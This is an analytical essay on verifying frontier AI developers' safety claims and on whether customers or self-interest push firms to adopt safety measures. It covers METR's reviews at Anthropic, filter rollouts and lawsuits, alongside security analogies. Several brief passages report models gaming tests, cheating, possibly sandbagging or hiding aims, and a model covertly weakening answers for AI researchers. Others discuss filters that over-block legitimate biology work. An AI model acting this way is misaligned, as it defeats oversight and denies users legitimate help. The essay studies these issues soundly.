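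Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether the most capable models are safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. Models also increasingly recognise tests, which makes the results weaker evidence because a model that behaves well when it notices a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

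Evaluators can partly compensate if they see more than the model's answers. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of the model cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that METR became more confident that the results were not misleading after OpenAI answered a list of questions. An outsider with only a GPT-5 account could not have asked those questions, and METR still depended partly on OpenAI's answers being true.

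### What the scorecards measure

Most comparisons of AI companies rely on what the companies disclose. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen of them made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as outside testing and the security of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments down into detailed criteria and scored each company on its publicly disclosed behaviour. Scores varied widely, with an average of a little over half and a high of 83%, for OpenAI.

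The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies got zero. Those eleven had not published evidence of protection that met the criteria, but it is very unlikely that they had left their weights unprotected. Companies have some reason to keep their defences secret, since publishing the details could help thieves. So a reader can learn almost nothing from a zero about how hard the weights would be to steal.

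The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* has a similar limitation. Its graders work largely from published documents and companies' answers to a survey, so a developer can improve its grade by explaining its existing practices better, and a careful but secretive developer will do badly.

Such scores still have some value because employees can compare a company's specific published claims with what they see at work. California's disclosure law requires companies to publish some of these claims. But the scores are much better evidence that a company has described a measure than that it has carried it out well.

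### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has gone further by working inside a developer. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research leaves less time to prepare for each new model, so Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats a doubling of the rate of progress as a danger threshold, if AI is plausibly responsible for much of it. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplied the effective resources behind a model by 9, a year at double speed would multiply them by 9 × 9 = 81.

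METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. According to METR's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic shared information on several stages of training, the computing power used for each, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one.

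Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR was therefore analysing scores that Anthropic had produced.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complicated work. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

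Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose the existence of the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

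Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, because evidence of how fast a developer is progressing may also show how it is doing so. Website owners don't have this problem, since a browser can check a site's encryption without learning anything useful to a competitor. But a company that wanted to withhold embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and readers have to rely on METR to tell the two cases apart.

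Redactions need not be this extensive. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted in the text.

### What METR found in Anthropic's own reports

METR's access also let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from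 one of the leading indicators in the private version.

METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was perhaps defensible as a summary of the central estimate, but it understated the acceleration by leaving out how close the estimate was to the threshold. A reader would naturally have inferred that the estimate was well below the threshold.

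In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed their early warning threshold by then.

METR had been more critical of the previous Risk Report, from February. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR objected to the sample size and to how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

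These reviews are good evidence that a capable outsider can find weaknesses in a developer's account of its own risks. The August problem would have been very hard to find from the public report alone. But METR published its review almost three months after Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had been using the models internally all that time.

### The grey zone

More access will not settle every disagreement. Karnofsky describes a grey zone in which a developer cannot show that a model's risk is low, but nobody else can show that it is high. Inconclusive biology tests left Anthropic in this position.

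Suppose the evidence places some measure of danger between a lower figure L and an upper figure U, and the safety limit is T. The developer can show that it is within the limit if U is below T, and a critic can show that it has crossed the limit if L is above T. If T falls between L and U, neither can prove their claim.

In one real case, METR used Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capabilities to estimate that Anthropic's progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, with the threshold of 2 well inside it. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

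When the evidence doesn't show whether the risk is high or low, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer must stop if the rule requires it to show that the risk is low before proceeding, but it can continue on the same evidence if the rule requires it to stop only after someone shows that the risk is high. A company with a valuable product will usually prefer the second rule, and even sincere employees may find the reassuring interpretation of the evidence more persuasive than they should.

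Further research narrows the range between L and U, but, as with the biology tests, the results may come too late to settle the question for the newest model.

The grey zone also makes it harder to put pressure on a developer. The cage-free campaign could accuse a company of still buying eggs from caged hens, and the company could hardly dispute it. A developer accused of crossing a danger threshold may reply with a technical argument about confidence intervals. That argument may be honest, but the developer is unlikely to lose many recruits or customers over it.

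### External review under Anthropic's policy

One reply is that outsiders don't need certainty if independent experts can see the private evidence and publish their judgement of it. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 sets out how this should work for the company's Risk Reports.

A reviewer gets a version of the report redacted only where the law requires it or to protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where the reviewer disagrees, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. The reviewer also assesses the redactions in the public version, including whether they affect any disagreement with the company. Reviewers may publish anything except confidential information.

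The policy also bars the reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors from having a financial stake in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic alongside its board, must approve the choice of reviewer.

Full external review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic's leaders or the Trust decide whether the redactions are significant. The Trust can also request a review in other cases, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object. Still, the company largely decides when it must be reviewed, and estimates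 have left it unclear whether the threshold has been crossed. After METR's November assessment, Mowshowitz quotes Cotra as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

Anthropic has also invited more scrutiny than this minimum. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. It has recruited SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators too. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

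Anderson's worry about lenient evaluators applies less to METR than to a firm that Anthropic pays. But METR depends on companies for access. It says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and free use of their models, and a company that dislikes a review can decline to take part in the next one. METR criticized the February and August reports, which suggests that the risk of losing access has not made it lenient, but an evaluator with a legal right of access would not face that risk.

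In the policy, Anthropic also promises that a third party will review roughly once a year whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. The review should show whether Anthropic took the promised steps, but under the policy it will not assess "substantive outcomes", and a developer could follow every procedure and still have an unsafe model.

### Inspection in other industries

Other dangerous industries don't rely on companies inviting their own inspectors. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examined seven American schemes for enforcing security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set them up believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. The study found that a scheme needs a capable organisation to run it, clear requirements, a way to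 verify compliance, and penalties. Where any of these was weak, firms complied less and left more gaps in their security.

They then outlined four approaches for AI. The ratings in the last column are their own judgements.

| Approach | How outsiders would check | What a developer would risk by failing | Expected level of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Audits, inspections in person, government attempts to break in, reports from whistleblowers | Penalties or suspension of its operations | High |
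| Approval to supply federal agencies | Regular scans and audits by an outside assessor | Loss of approval | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Regular scans and audits by an outside assessor | Loss of certification and public disclosure | Medium to low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | No common system of checks | No formal penalty | Low |

Government enforcement would cover every high-risk developer, including those that would never volunteer for evaluation, but it would impose the highest costs. A certificate from an industry body would be cheaper and would help customers tell which developers have a measure in place, but the body might keep its standards low to attract members.

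All four RAND approaches concern security, such as preventing the theft of model weights. Inspectors can check a developer's locks and access records against a written standard, and government testers can try to break in. If the testers succeed, the developer cannot plausibly argue that its protection was adequate. The approaches are therefore a good way to verify the security of model weights, which is among the hardest things for an ordinary outsider to check. They are less useful for dangers such as a model with hidden aims, because inspectors would have no settled test to apply.

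### What a checkable claim would need

Cotra points out that AI companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly verify or falsify. She worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature until they do. A claim like "We believe the risk is low" is very hard to check, because people can disagree about what counts as low and what evidence would disprove it.

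A developer could make a much more specific claim about a filter. For example, it might say that the filter examined at least 99.9% of conversations with a named model between March and May, and that independent testers who spent 2,000 hours attacking the filter found no method that worked on every question in an agreed set. An auditor could check the first part against the company's records, and another team could check the second by repeating the tests. They would have a good chance of discovering if either part were false.

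To make such a claim useful, the developer and its evaluators would have to agree on the test and the passing score before seeing the results. Otherwise the developer could choose whichever analysis looked best, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much that choice can matter. The evaluators would also need to see the underlying records, be free to publish a negative result, and repeat the check regularly, since a filter that worked in March might have a gap by June.

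According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests matter as well as access. If only one team has seen the evidence, everyone else has to trust that team. A second team that independently reached the same result would make the claim considerably more credible, even if the public never saw the data.

Developers could make claims of this kind now about filters, the protection of model weights, and whether they ran a promised test before release. They cannot yet make such a claim about whether a model has hidden aims, because nobody knows what test the model would have to pass.

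## Whether users ask for the measure

Even if outsiders can see a measure, customers reward the firm for it only if they want it. If they dislike it, the reward D in the adoption condition is negative, and the firm does better when nobody notices the measure.

Users want their accounts protected, but few have been willing to make much effort to protect them. Yet people who contrast web security with AI safety usually assume that D was large for security.

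### Why users ignore security advice

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users who ignore security advice are mostly making a sensible choice. He gives the example of an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim 10 hours to clean up, which averages six minutes a year per user. Even advice that prevented every such attack would waste time overall if following it took each user more than about one second a day.

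The same reasoning applies to phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks people into handing over their passwords. Herley put American losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 33 cents pays for less than three minutes of a user's time. Learning to spot fake web addresses and checking them for a year takes longer than that. Banks also refunded nearly all the stolen money, so users themselves lost even less.

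Herley's rule is that advice is worth following only if it costs the user less than Δp·H, where Δp is the reduction in the user's chance of harm and H is the harm to a victim. Δp·H is the first term of the adoption condition, with the user in the firm's place. Security experts tend to talk about H, but users respond to their average loss. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing in a year, so a victim's loss was roughly 270 times the average loss per user.

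Herley acknowledged that there was little good data on how often most attacks succeeded. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people, such as friends who receive scam messages from a hijacked account. That omission would matter a great deal in judging whether the advice was good for society, but much less in explaining why users ignored it.

### Two-factor login as an option and as a default

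Two-factor login is a good test of demand because it was free and visible, and it protected the user's own account. In January 2018, nearly seven years after Google launched it, fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it, according to CyberScoop's *Less than 10 percent of Google users turn on two-factor authentication*. On Twitter, only 2.3% of users had it in the second half of 2020, according to the company transparency report cited in *Despite all the advice, 97.7% of Twitter users have still not enabled* (Cluley, 2021).

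In 2018, Google engineer Grzegorz Milka said the company had not made two-factor login compulsory because it worried about how many people this would drive away, according to the privacy association IAPP. In 2021 Google began switching it on for users automatically. Google's announcement *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reports that by February 2022 the company had done so for more than 150 million people and had also required it of more than 2 million YouTube creators. It also reports a 50% decrease in compromised accounts among these users.

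SC Magazine describes the 50% figure as a comparison with accounts Google had not enrolled. If so, some of the difference may come from the kinds of accounts in each group. Kim says Google was happy with users' response but doesn't say how many people left or switched the feature off. The 150 million are also a small share of the billions who use Google's products. Still, the default reached many people who had ignored the option for years, and Google evidently thought the result was good enough to continue.

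Some organisations did demand security, usually because they would have to pay for a failure. American rules limited a bank customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reported it within two days, and many banks promised to refund everything. Banks also had to help the victims. Herley calculated that if a tenth of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers needed staff to reset their passwords, at $10 each, the bank would spend $48 million, nearly as much as his estimate of all American phishing losses.

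There was demand for security, but much of it came from organisations that could count their losses and set conditions for their suppliers. Large companies had long used two-factor login internally, and Kim notes that the Biden administration ordered federal agencies to adopt it. The card companies required HTTPS, and some customers reconsidered Microsoft's web server in 2001.

### What AI customers want for themselves

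Customers have stronger reasons to care about an AI model's reliability than about password rules. If an assistant invents a legal precedent or an agent deletes a company's files, the customer suffers at once and knows whom to blame. This fits Adler's observation that developers hurry to fix unreliable models. The developer makes the fix, so customers don't have to follow any advice.

Tsoy's model of competing travel agencies describes this kind of demand. It assumes that extra safety training does not make the AI less useful. That assumption is reasonable for correcting a chatbot's bad advice, but not for a filter that also blocks legitimate research.

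Even customers' demand for reliability covers only the errors they notice. In F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 American and British users, 42% said they felt uncertain because they could not tell whether an answer was accurate. More than a third rarely or never checked answers that sounded confident. F-Secure sells security products, so it benefits from public worry about AI, but the second figure suggests that many users are not cautious. A developer might fix an obvious fault within days and leave a subtle one for months without losing many customers.

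Honest customers gain almost nothing from a weapons filter on their own accounts, because they aren't planning an attack. They are protected by the filter on the attacker's account, which they can't secure by choosing a more careful developer for themselves.

Some measures benefit both users and other people. An agent that reliably follows its owner's instructions is less likely to damage the owner's data or anyone else's. Customers will pay for that reliability in everyday work, but they are unlikely to press a developer about a rare failure that none of them has encountered.

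Users don't always want protection for themselves either. The Decision Lab's *Ethical AI as a Market Differentiator* describes Sam Altman's announcement that OpenAI would loosen ChatGPT's limits for adults, letting it act more like a friend and produce erotic content. OpenAI had previously banned these features because they might create unhealthy attachments. The Decision Lab, a consultancy, argues that safer chatbots are good business, but it took the announcement as a sign that many AI executives think the opposite.

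### The launch of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that passed many requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and showed users a notice when this happened. Anthropic said that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the filters would catch some harmless requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while the company improved the filters.

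The angriest reaction was to a different safeguard, under which Fable 5 could give deliberately weakened answers to people who asked for help building frontier AI models, without telling them. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, quoted the policy analyst Dean Ball calling it "shockingly hostile".

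Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop these refusals altogether. Other critics objected mainly to the secrecy. This case suggests that a developer that hides a safeguard customers dislike can lose more goodwill when they discover it than it would have lost by refusing openly.

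The biology filters took longer to change. Anthropic rewrote the rules defining permitted and forbidden subjects, consulted experts and retrained the filter. In August it reported that these changes had cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. It also checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests and research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Complaints probably sped up the work, though Anthropic had said at launch that it planned to narrow the filters.

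Professional biologists still had reason to complain after the update, because Fable 5 continued to block much of virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users can turn off the automatic switch to another model, but then a blocked request pauses the conversation. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces an answer, including those caught by the biology filter. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but a researcher whose harmless question is blocked may also be charged.

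*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also in The Batch, presents the cheaper Claude Opus 5 as an answer to many of the complaints about Fable 5. Opus 5 does not divert questions about biology or chemistry, and it diverts fewer about cybersecurity. Anthropic allows the biology questions on the grounds that the model is less dangerous in that area, so the change was not simply a concession. Still, a frustrated customer could stay with Anthropic and choose a model with fewer restrictions.

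None of this shows how many customers left because of the safeguards. People who complain online may keep their subscriptions, and a company may move its work to a rival without complaining.

### What people say they would pay

Surveys find that many users worry about AI, but most of that worry is about their own interests and much of it leads to little action. In F-Secure's survey, 84% of active users worried about at least two problems with chatbots and still used them every week. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between privacy concerns and behaviour among 300 American ChatGPT users.

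Choice experiments come closer to measuring demand because they make people give something up. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American AI users to choose six times between two imaginary subscriptions or neither. The subscriptions varied in price and in how they handled users' data. Zou, who works at the company Profound, estimated how large a price difference would offset each feature.

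| Feature | Estimated value to users, per month |
|---|---|
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 |

These payments are hypothetical. More than 80% of participants were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% said they had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Ignorance may explain part of the gap, since about 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained models on their conversations. Those who knew used more privacy tools than equally concerned participants who didn't. Clearer information might increase demand for privacy, though Zou's data cannot show that knowledge caused the difference.

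Zou's results also suggest that trust is not enough to win the market. Among people who ranked both companies' assistants, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, but Claude was the main assistant of only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people with more trust in AI were more likely to say they would pay for an AI agent, but did not find that they would pay more for it. A reputation for safety might therefore bring a developer some customers without letting it charge them more.

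The demand for privacy can also work against the protection of other people. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all business customers' conversations for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. It promised to log every time a person looked at them, to delete nearly all of them afterwards and not to train on them. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, from the research firm Forrester, still covered the policy as a supplier risk, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* called it "onerous". Zou's participants, who were consumers, put the highest value on keeping human reviewers out of their conversations, but investigating misuse sometimes requires a person to read them.

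None of Zou's features protected third parties. Nor do any of the features listed for a 2026 experiment in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register studies in advance; these include price, accuracy, privacy and usage limits. Studies like these can measure what buyers would pay for a better product, but not what they would pay to keep a stranger from getting help with a weapon.

### How far demand can carry each measure

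The evidence supports different expectations for different measures.

| Measure | What an honest customer gains | Likely effect of customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors, and agents that do not damage data | A better product | Strong pressure to fix faults that customers notice |
| Privacy protections | Control over their own information | Some pressure, especially where customers can compare products |
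| Filters on dangerous requests | Very little directly | Pressure for fewer wrongful refusals, but little for having filters at all |
| Keeping conversations to look for misuse | Very little, and less privacy | Pressure against the measure |
| Delaying a model for more safety tests | Perhaps a more reliable model, but later | Pressure against long delays |

A measure can spread even when few users ask for it. Most Google users never asked for two-factor login, but it spread among them once Google made it the default. An AI developer can add a weapons filter the same way if the filter is inexpensive and customers will tolerate it. But Google was protecting the same users it inconvenienced. A developer whose filter mostly protects other people has less to offer customers who complain about it.

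Developers already have much of the purchasing data that would show how much customers will tolerate. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology filter on its own services in early August, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Anthropic could check whether biology customers' spending rose on its own services before it rose on the others. If it did, the size of the increase would give an estimate of the sales lost to the earlier, broader filter. If spending did not change, the commercial damage may have been smaller than the complaints suggested.

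Researchers could test individual users with real money. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of several AI assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random, and anyone who had bid at least its cost could buy it at that cost. A higher bid didn't raise the price, so people had no reason to understate what the assistant was worth to them. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) also gave its 610 participants an incentive to say honestly what they would pay for a label showing whether an AI system had data security problems.

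The same method could compare two versions of an assistant that differ only in whether the developer blocks weapons requests from all users. The difference between the bids would estimate D for that safeguard, including whether it is negative. Contracts would give the best evidence about companies and governments. If these buyers regularly paid more to developers with independent safety tests, or refused to buy from those without them, demand could support much more than the consumer evidence suggests.

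## Who is harmed when the measure is missing

A firm may adopt a measure that no customer asks for if the firm itself would suffer without it. The adoption condition represents this with s, the share of the harm that falls on the firm. Some security practices mainly protect the firm that adopts them and its customers. Practices that protect only strangers have generally spread less, although self-interest has not always been enough to spread the first kind.

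### Google's change to Gmail

On 12 January 2010, Google announced that attackers had broken into its own systems the month before. According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), the attackers operated from China, stole intellectual property, and also targeted at least twenty other large companies. On the same day, Google began turning on encryption, which had been optional since 2008, for all Gmail users.

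There is only weak evidence that Google made HTTPS the default in Gmail because it had become a victim, although the timing suggests it. Schillace (2010), in *Default https access for Gmail*, wrote that encryption could make mail slower and that Google had spent the previous few months studying whether the extra security was worth the delay. Silicon Republic's *Gmail goes HTTPS by default* (2010) also reports that 37 academics had written to Google's chief executive in June 2009 asking for the change.

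Encrypting the connection between a reader and Gmail would not have stopped a thief who was already inside Google's systems. Google also found that outsiders had been reading the mail of dozens of human rights advocates, though not through any breach at Google, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A new approach to China*. The attack on Google probably hastened a decision the company was already considering.

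Google still had a clear interest in the change, because its own users might have left if strangers kept reading their mail.

### Filtering forged addresses

Every packet of data sent over the internet carries a return address, which the sender can forge. An attacker can send small requests to many servers, listing the victim's address as the return address. The servers then send much larger replies to the victim, which may not be able to handle the traffic. In 2018, attacks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, reached 1.35 trillion bits per second.

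The network an attacker uses could stop forged packets by checking return addresses and blocking packets whose addresses don't belong to that network. Engineers have recommended this filter since about 2000. But it does nothing to protect the network that installs it, which can still receive forged packets from other networks. The operator bears the cost of the filter while the rest of the internet benefits (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020, *SAVing the Internet*).

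*Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) measured how many networks had the filter. Volunteers installed a program that sent forged packets to the researchers' servers. If the packets arrived, the volunteer's network had not blocked them. By August 2019, the tests had covered about a tenth of the networks on the internet. The volunteers were not a random sample, and people interested in security were probably more likely to take part.

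In the year to August 2019, 25.2% of the tested networks let forged packets out from at least one part of the network. This and the later figures are for IPv4, the older system of internet addresses. Many home routers rewrite forged addresses, which hides the lack of a filter. Among networks tested without such a router in the way, 30.5% failed, compared with 20.4% in a week of tests in May 2006. The share of address blocks that failed fell slightly over the same period, from 18.3% to 14.9%. From both comparisons, Luckie and colleagues concluded that filtering had not generally improved in thirteen years.

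The failure rate has not improved much since. *State of IP Spoofing*, from CAIDA, the research centre that runs the tests, shows that 579 of 2,686 networks (22%) failed in the latest year. The fall from 25.2% could easily reflect a different group of volunteers.

The tests may also miss some forged traffic. *Martians Among Us* (2025) looked for networks carrying packets with return addresses that should never appear on the public internet. The volunteers had also tested some of these networks, and about 63% of those had passed. Some that passed may filter their own customers' packets but forward forged ones from other networks.

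### What failed to change the operators' minds

Luckie and colleagues also looked at several attempts to persuade operators to filter. They sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed the test, with no measurable effect. They then began posting monthly lists of these networks to operators' mailing groups, and the fixes they detected doubled, from 10.6 a month to 21.5. Even so, they found that address blocks with no sign of a fix outnumbered fixed ones by nearly thirteen to one.

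Public promises made no visible difference. By 2019, 159 organisations had committed to filtering out forged packets through the industry initiative MANRS. In tests probably run by ordinary visitors to the networks, 25.0% of these organisations' networks failed, compared with 22.0% of networks in general. Counting signatures would have been a very poor guide to who was filtering. The US National Science Foundation also asked universities applying for certain network grants to address the problem. Three of the 22 winners still let forged packets out, while none of the ten institutions in a comparison group did.

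All this fits the theory that firms neglect measures that protect only other people, but another of the researchers' results fits it less well. A similar filter blocks packets that arrive from outside with a forged source address from inside the network. This filter protects the operator's own computers, yet 67% of networks lacked it somewhere, far more than lacked the filter that protects strangers. So a firm can also neglect its own safety, perhaps because nobody has noticed the problem or has time to fix it.

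The private emails do seem to have helped with this second filter. After the researchers stopped sending them, fixes fell to about one a month, although they later rose again for unknown reasons. The numbers are small, but they are some evidence that a warning is more likely to work when the firm that receives it is the one in danger.

Luckie and colleagues thought the remaining networks would probably adopt filtering only if equipment makers turned it on by default. An operator would then have to turn it off to leave strangers unprotected.

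### Email administrators

Forged email involves a similar conflict of interest. The owner of a domain, such as a company's web address, can publish records that help other people's mail services recognise forgeries. One record lists the computers allowed to send the domain's mail, another lets recipients check a digital signature, and a third specifies how to handle messages that fail. In 2015, about 40% of the million most popular domains published the first record and 1% published the third.

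Hu, Peng and Wang (2017), in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, asked the email administrators of 4,000 popular domains why adoption was so low. Only nine took part, so their answers can suggest reasons but not show how common those reasons are. One said, "If I am an email provider, I am not motivated to set up SPF" (the first of the three records), but wanted everyone who wrote to the provider's customers to set it up.

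The administrators' own systems followed this pattern. Of the eight that Hu and colleagues could examine, seven checked incoming mail in all three ways, which protected their own users, but only three published both the first and third records. Administrators said that a domain faced no general penalty for publishing nothing. Banks and popular online services had a better reason to publish records, because criminals often impersonate them.

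### Where frontier safety measures fall

Frontier safety measures vary in the same way. The table shows who is likely to suffer first if a measure is missing, and how the developer might also be harmed.

| Measure | Who suffers first without it | How the developer might suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | The developer | It loses business to whoever has the copy |
| Safeguards for vulnerable users | Users and their families | They sue, or customers leave |
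| Filters on questions about weapons | Strangers | Victims sue, if they can trace the harm |
| Tests for a model with hidden aims | Possibly everyone | The disaster ruins the company or kills its leaders |

### Theft of model weights

Developers have a strong commercial reason to protect their model weights, but it covers only their own loss.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the theft of a model would cost its developer $20 billion and other people $80 billion. A defence that lowers the chance of theft by 5 percentage points is worth $1 billion to the developer (5% × $20 billion) and $5 billion to everyone, including the developer (5% × $100 billion). Without outside pressure, the developer would pay $500 million for this defence but not $3 billion, even though the total benefit would exceed either price.

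RAND defines five security levels for protecting model weights, based on which attackers a developer could probably stop. The first is meant to stop amateurs, the second and third professional criminals and disloyal staff, and the fourth routine operations by leading state hackers. The highest, SL5, is meant to withstand the most capable states when stealing the weights is one of their top priorities.

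Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if the best-resourced states made the weights a top target, protecting them would require extreme defences. He thinks a company could not put these in place in the near term and still develop models quickly, so he expects SL5, which RAND considers out of reach for now, to require something close to a pause.

Even a less ambitious goal caused confusion at Anthropic. Some people thought the company's security standard meant that skilled employees with authorised access to the weights could not steal them. Karnofsky considers this unrealistic in the time available. The company did work hard to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy a very large file unnoticed.

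Self-interest should therefore lead developers to protect their weights well, but probably not to the level of SL5. That last step would cost them much more, and a large part of the benefit would go to people whom a hostile state might otherwise harm with the model.

### Lawsuits over harm to users

Courts can make a developer pay when its model harms users. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The states coordinated the suits and use the same lawyers (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

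The states mainly accuse OpenAI of describing its products as safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of making its models flatter users to keep them engaged. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

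OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It said no system could be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections and parental controls. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states' allegations may all concern events before that launch. But in October the watchdog Common Sense Media said some of the new protections did not work as intended.

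The eight states followed Florida, which had sued in June. Gold reports in *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it’s unsafe for children* that Florida also accused OpenAI of negligence and of breaking product liability laws, and wanted to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Private plaintiffs have filed dozens more suits.

These cases could become expensive. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. It also agreed to add safety measures, and quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A company that has to pay for a safeguard has good reason to want its rivals to pay for one too, and OpenAI now wants states to write policies for the whole AI industry.

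The suits are therefore some evidence that s is substantial for harm to users. But a developer could reduce some of its legal risk by promising less, without making its product safer, because the states mainly complain about false assurances of safety. Florida's negligence and product liability claims are harder to avoid that way, since they concern how OpenAI made and sold the product.

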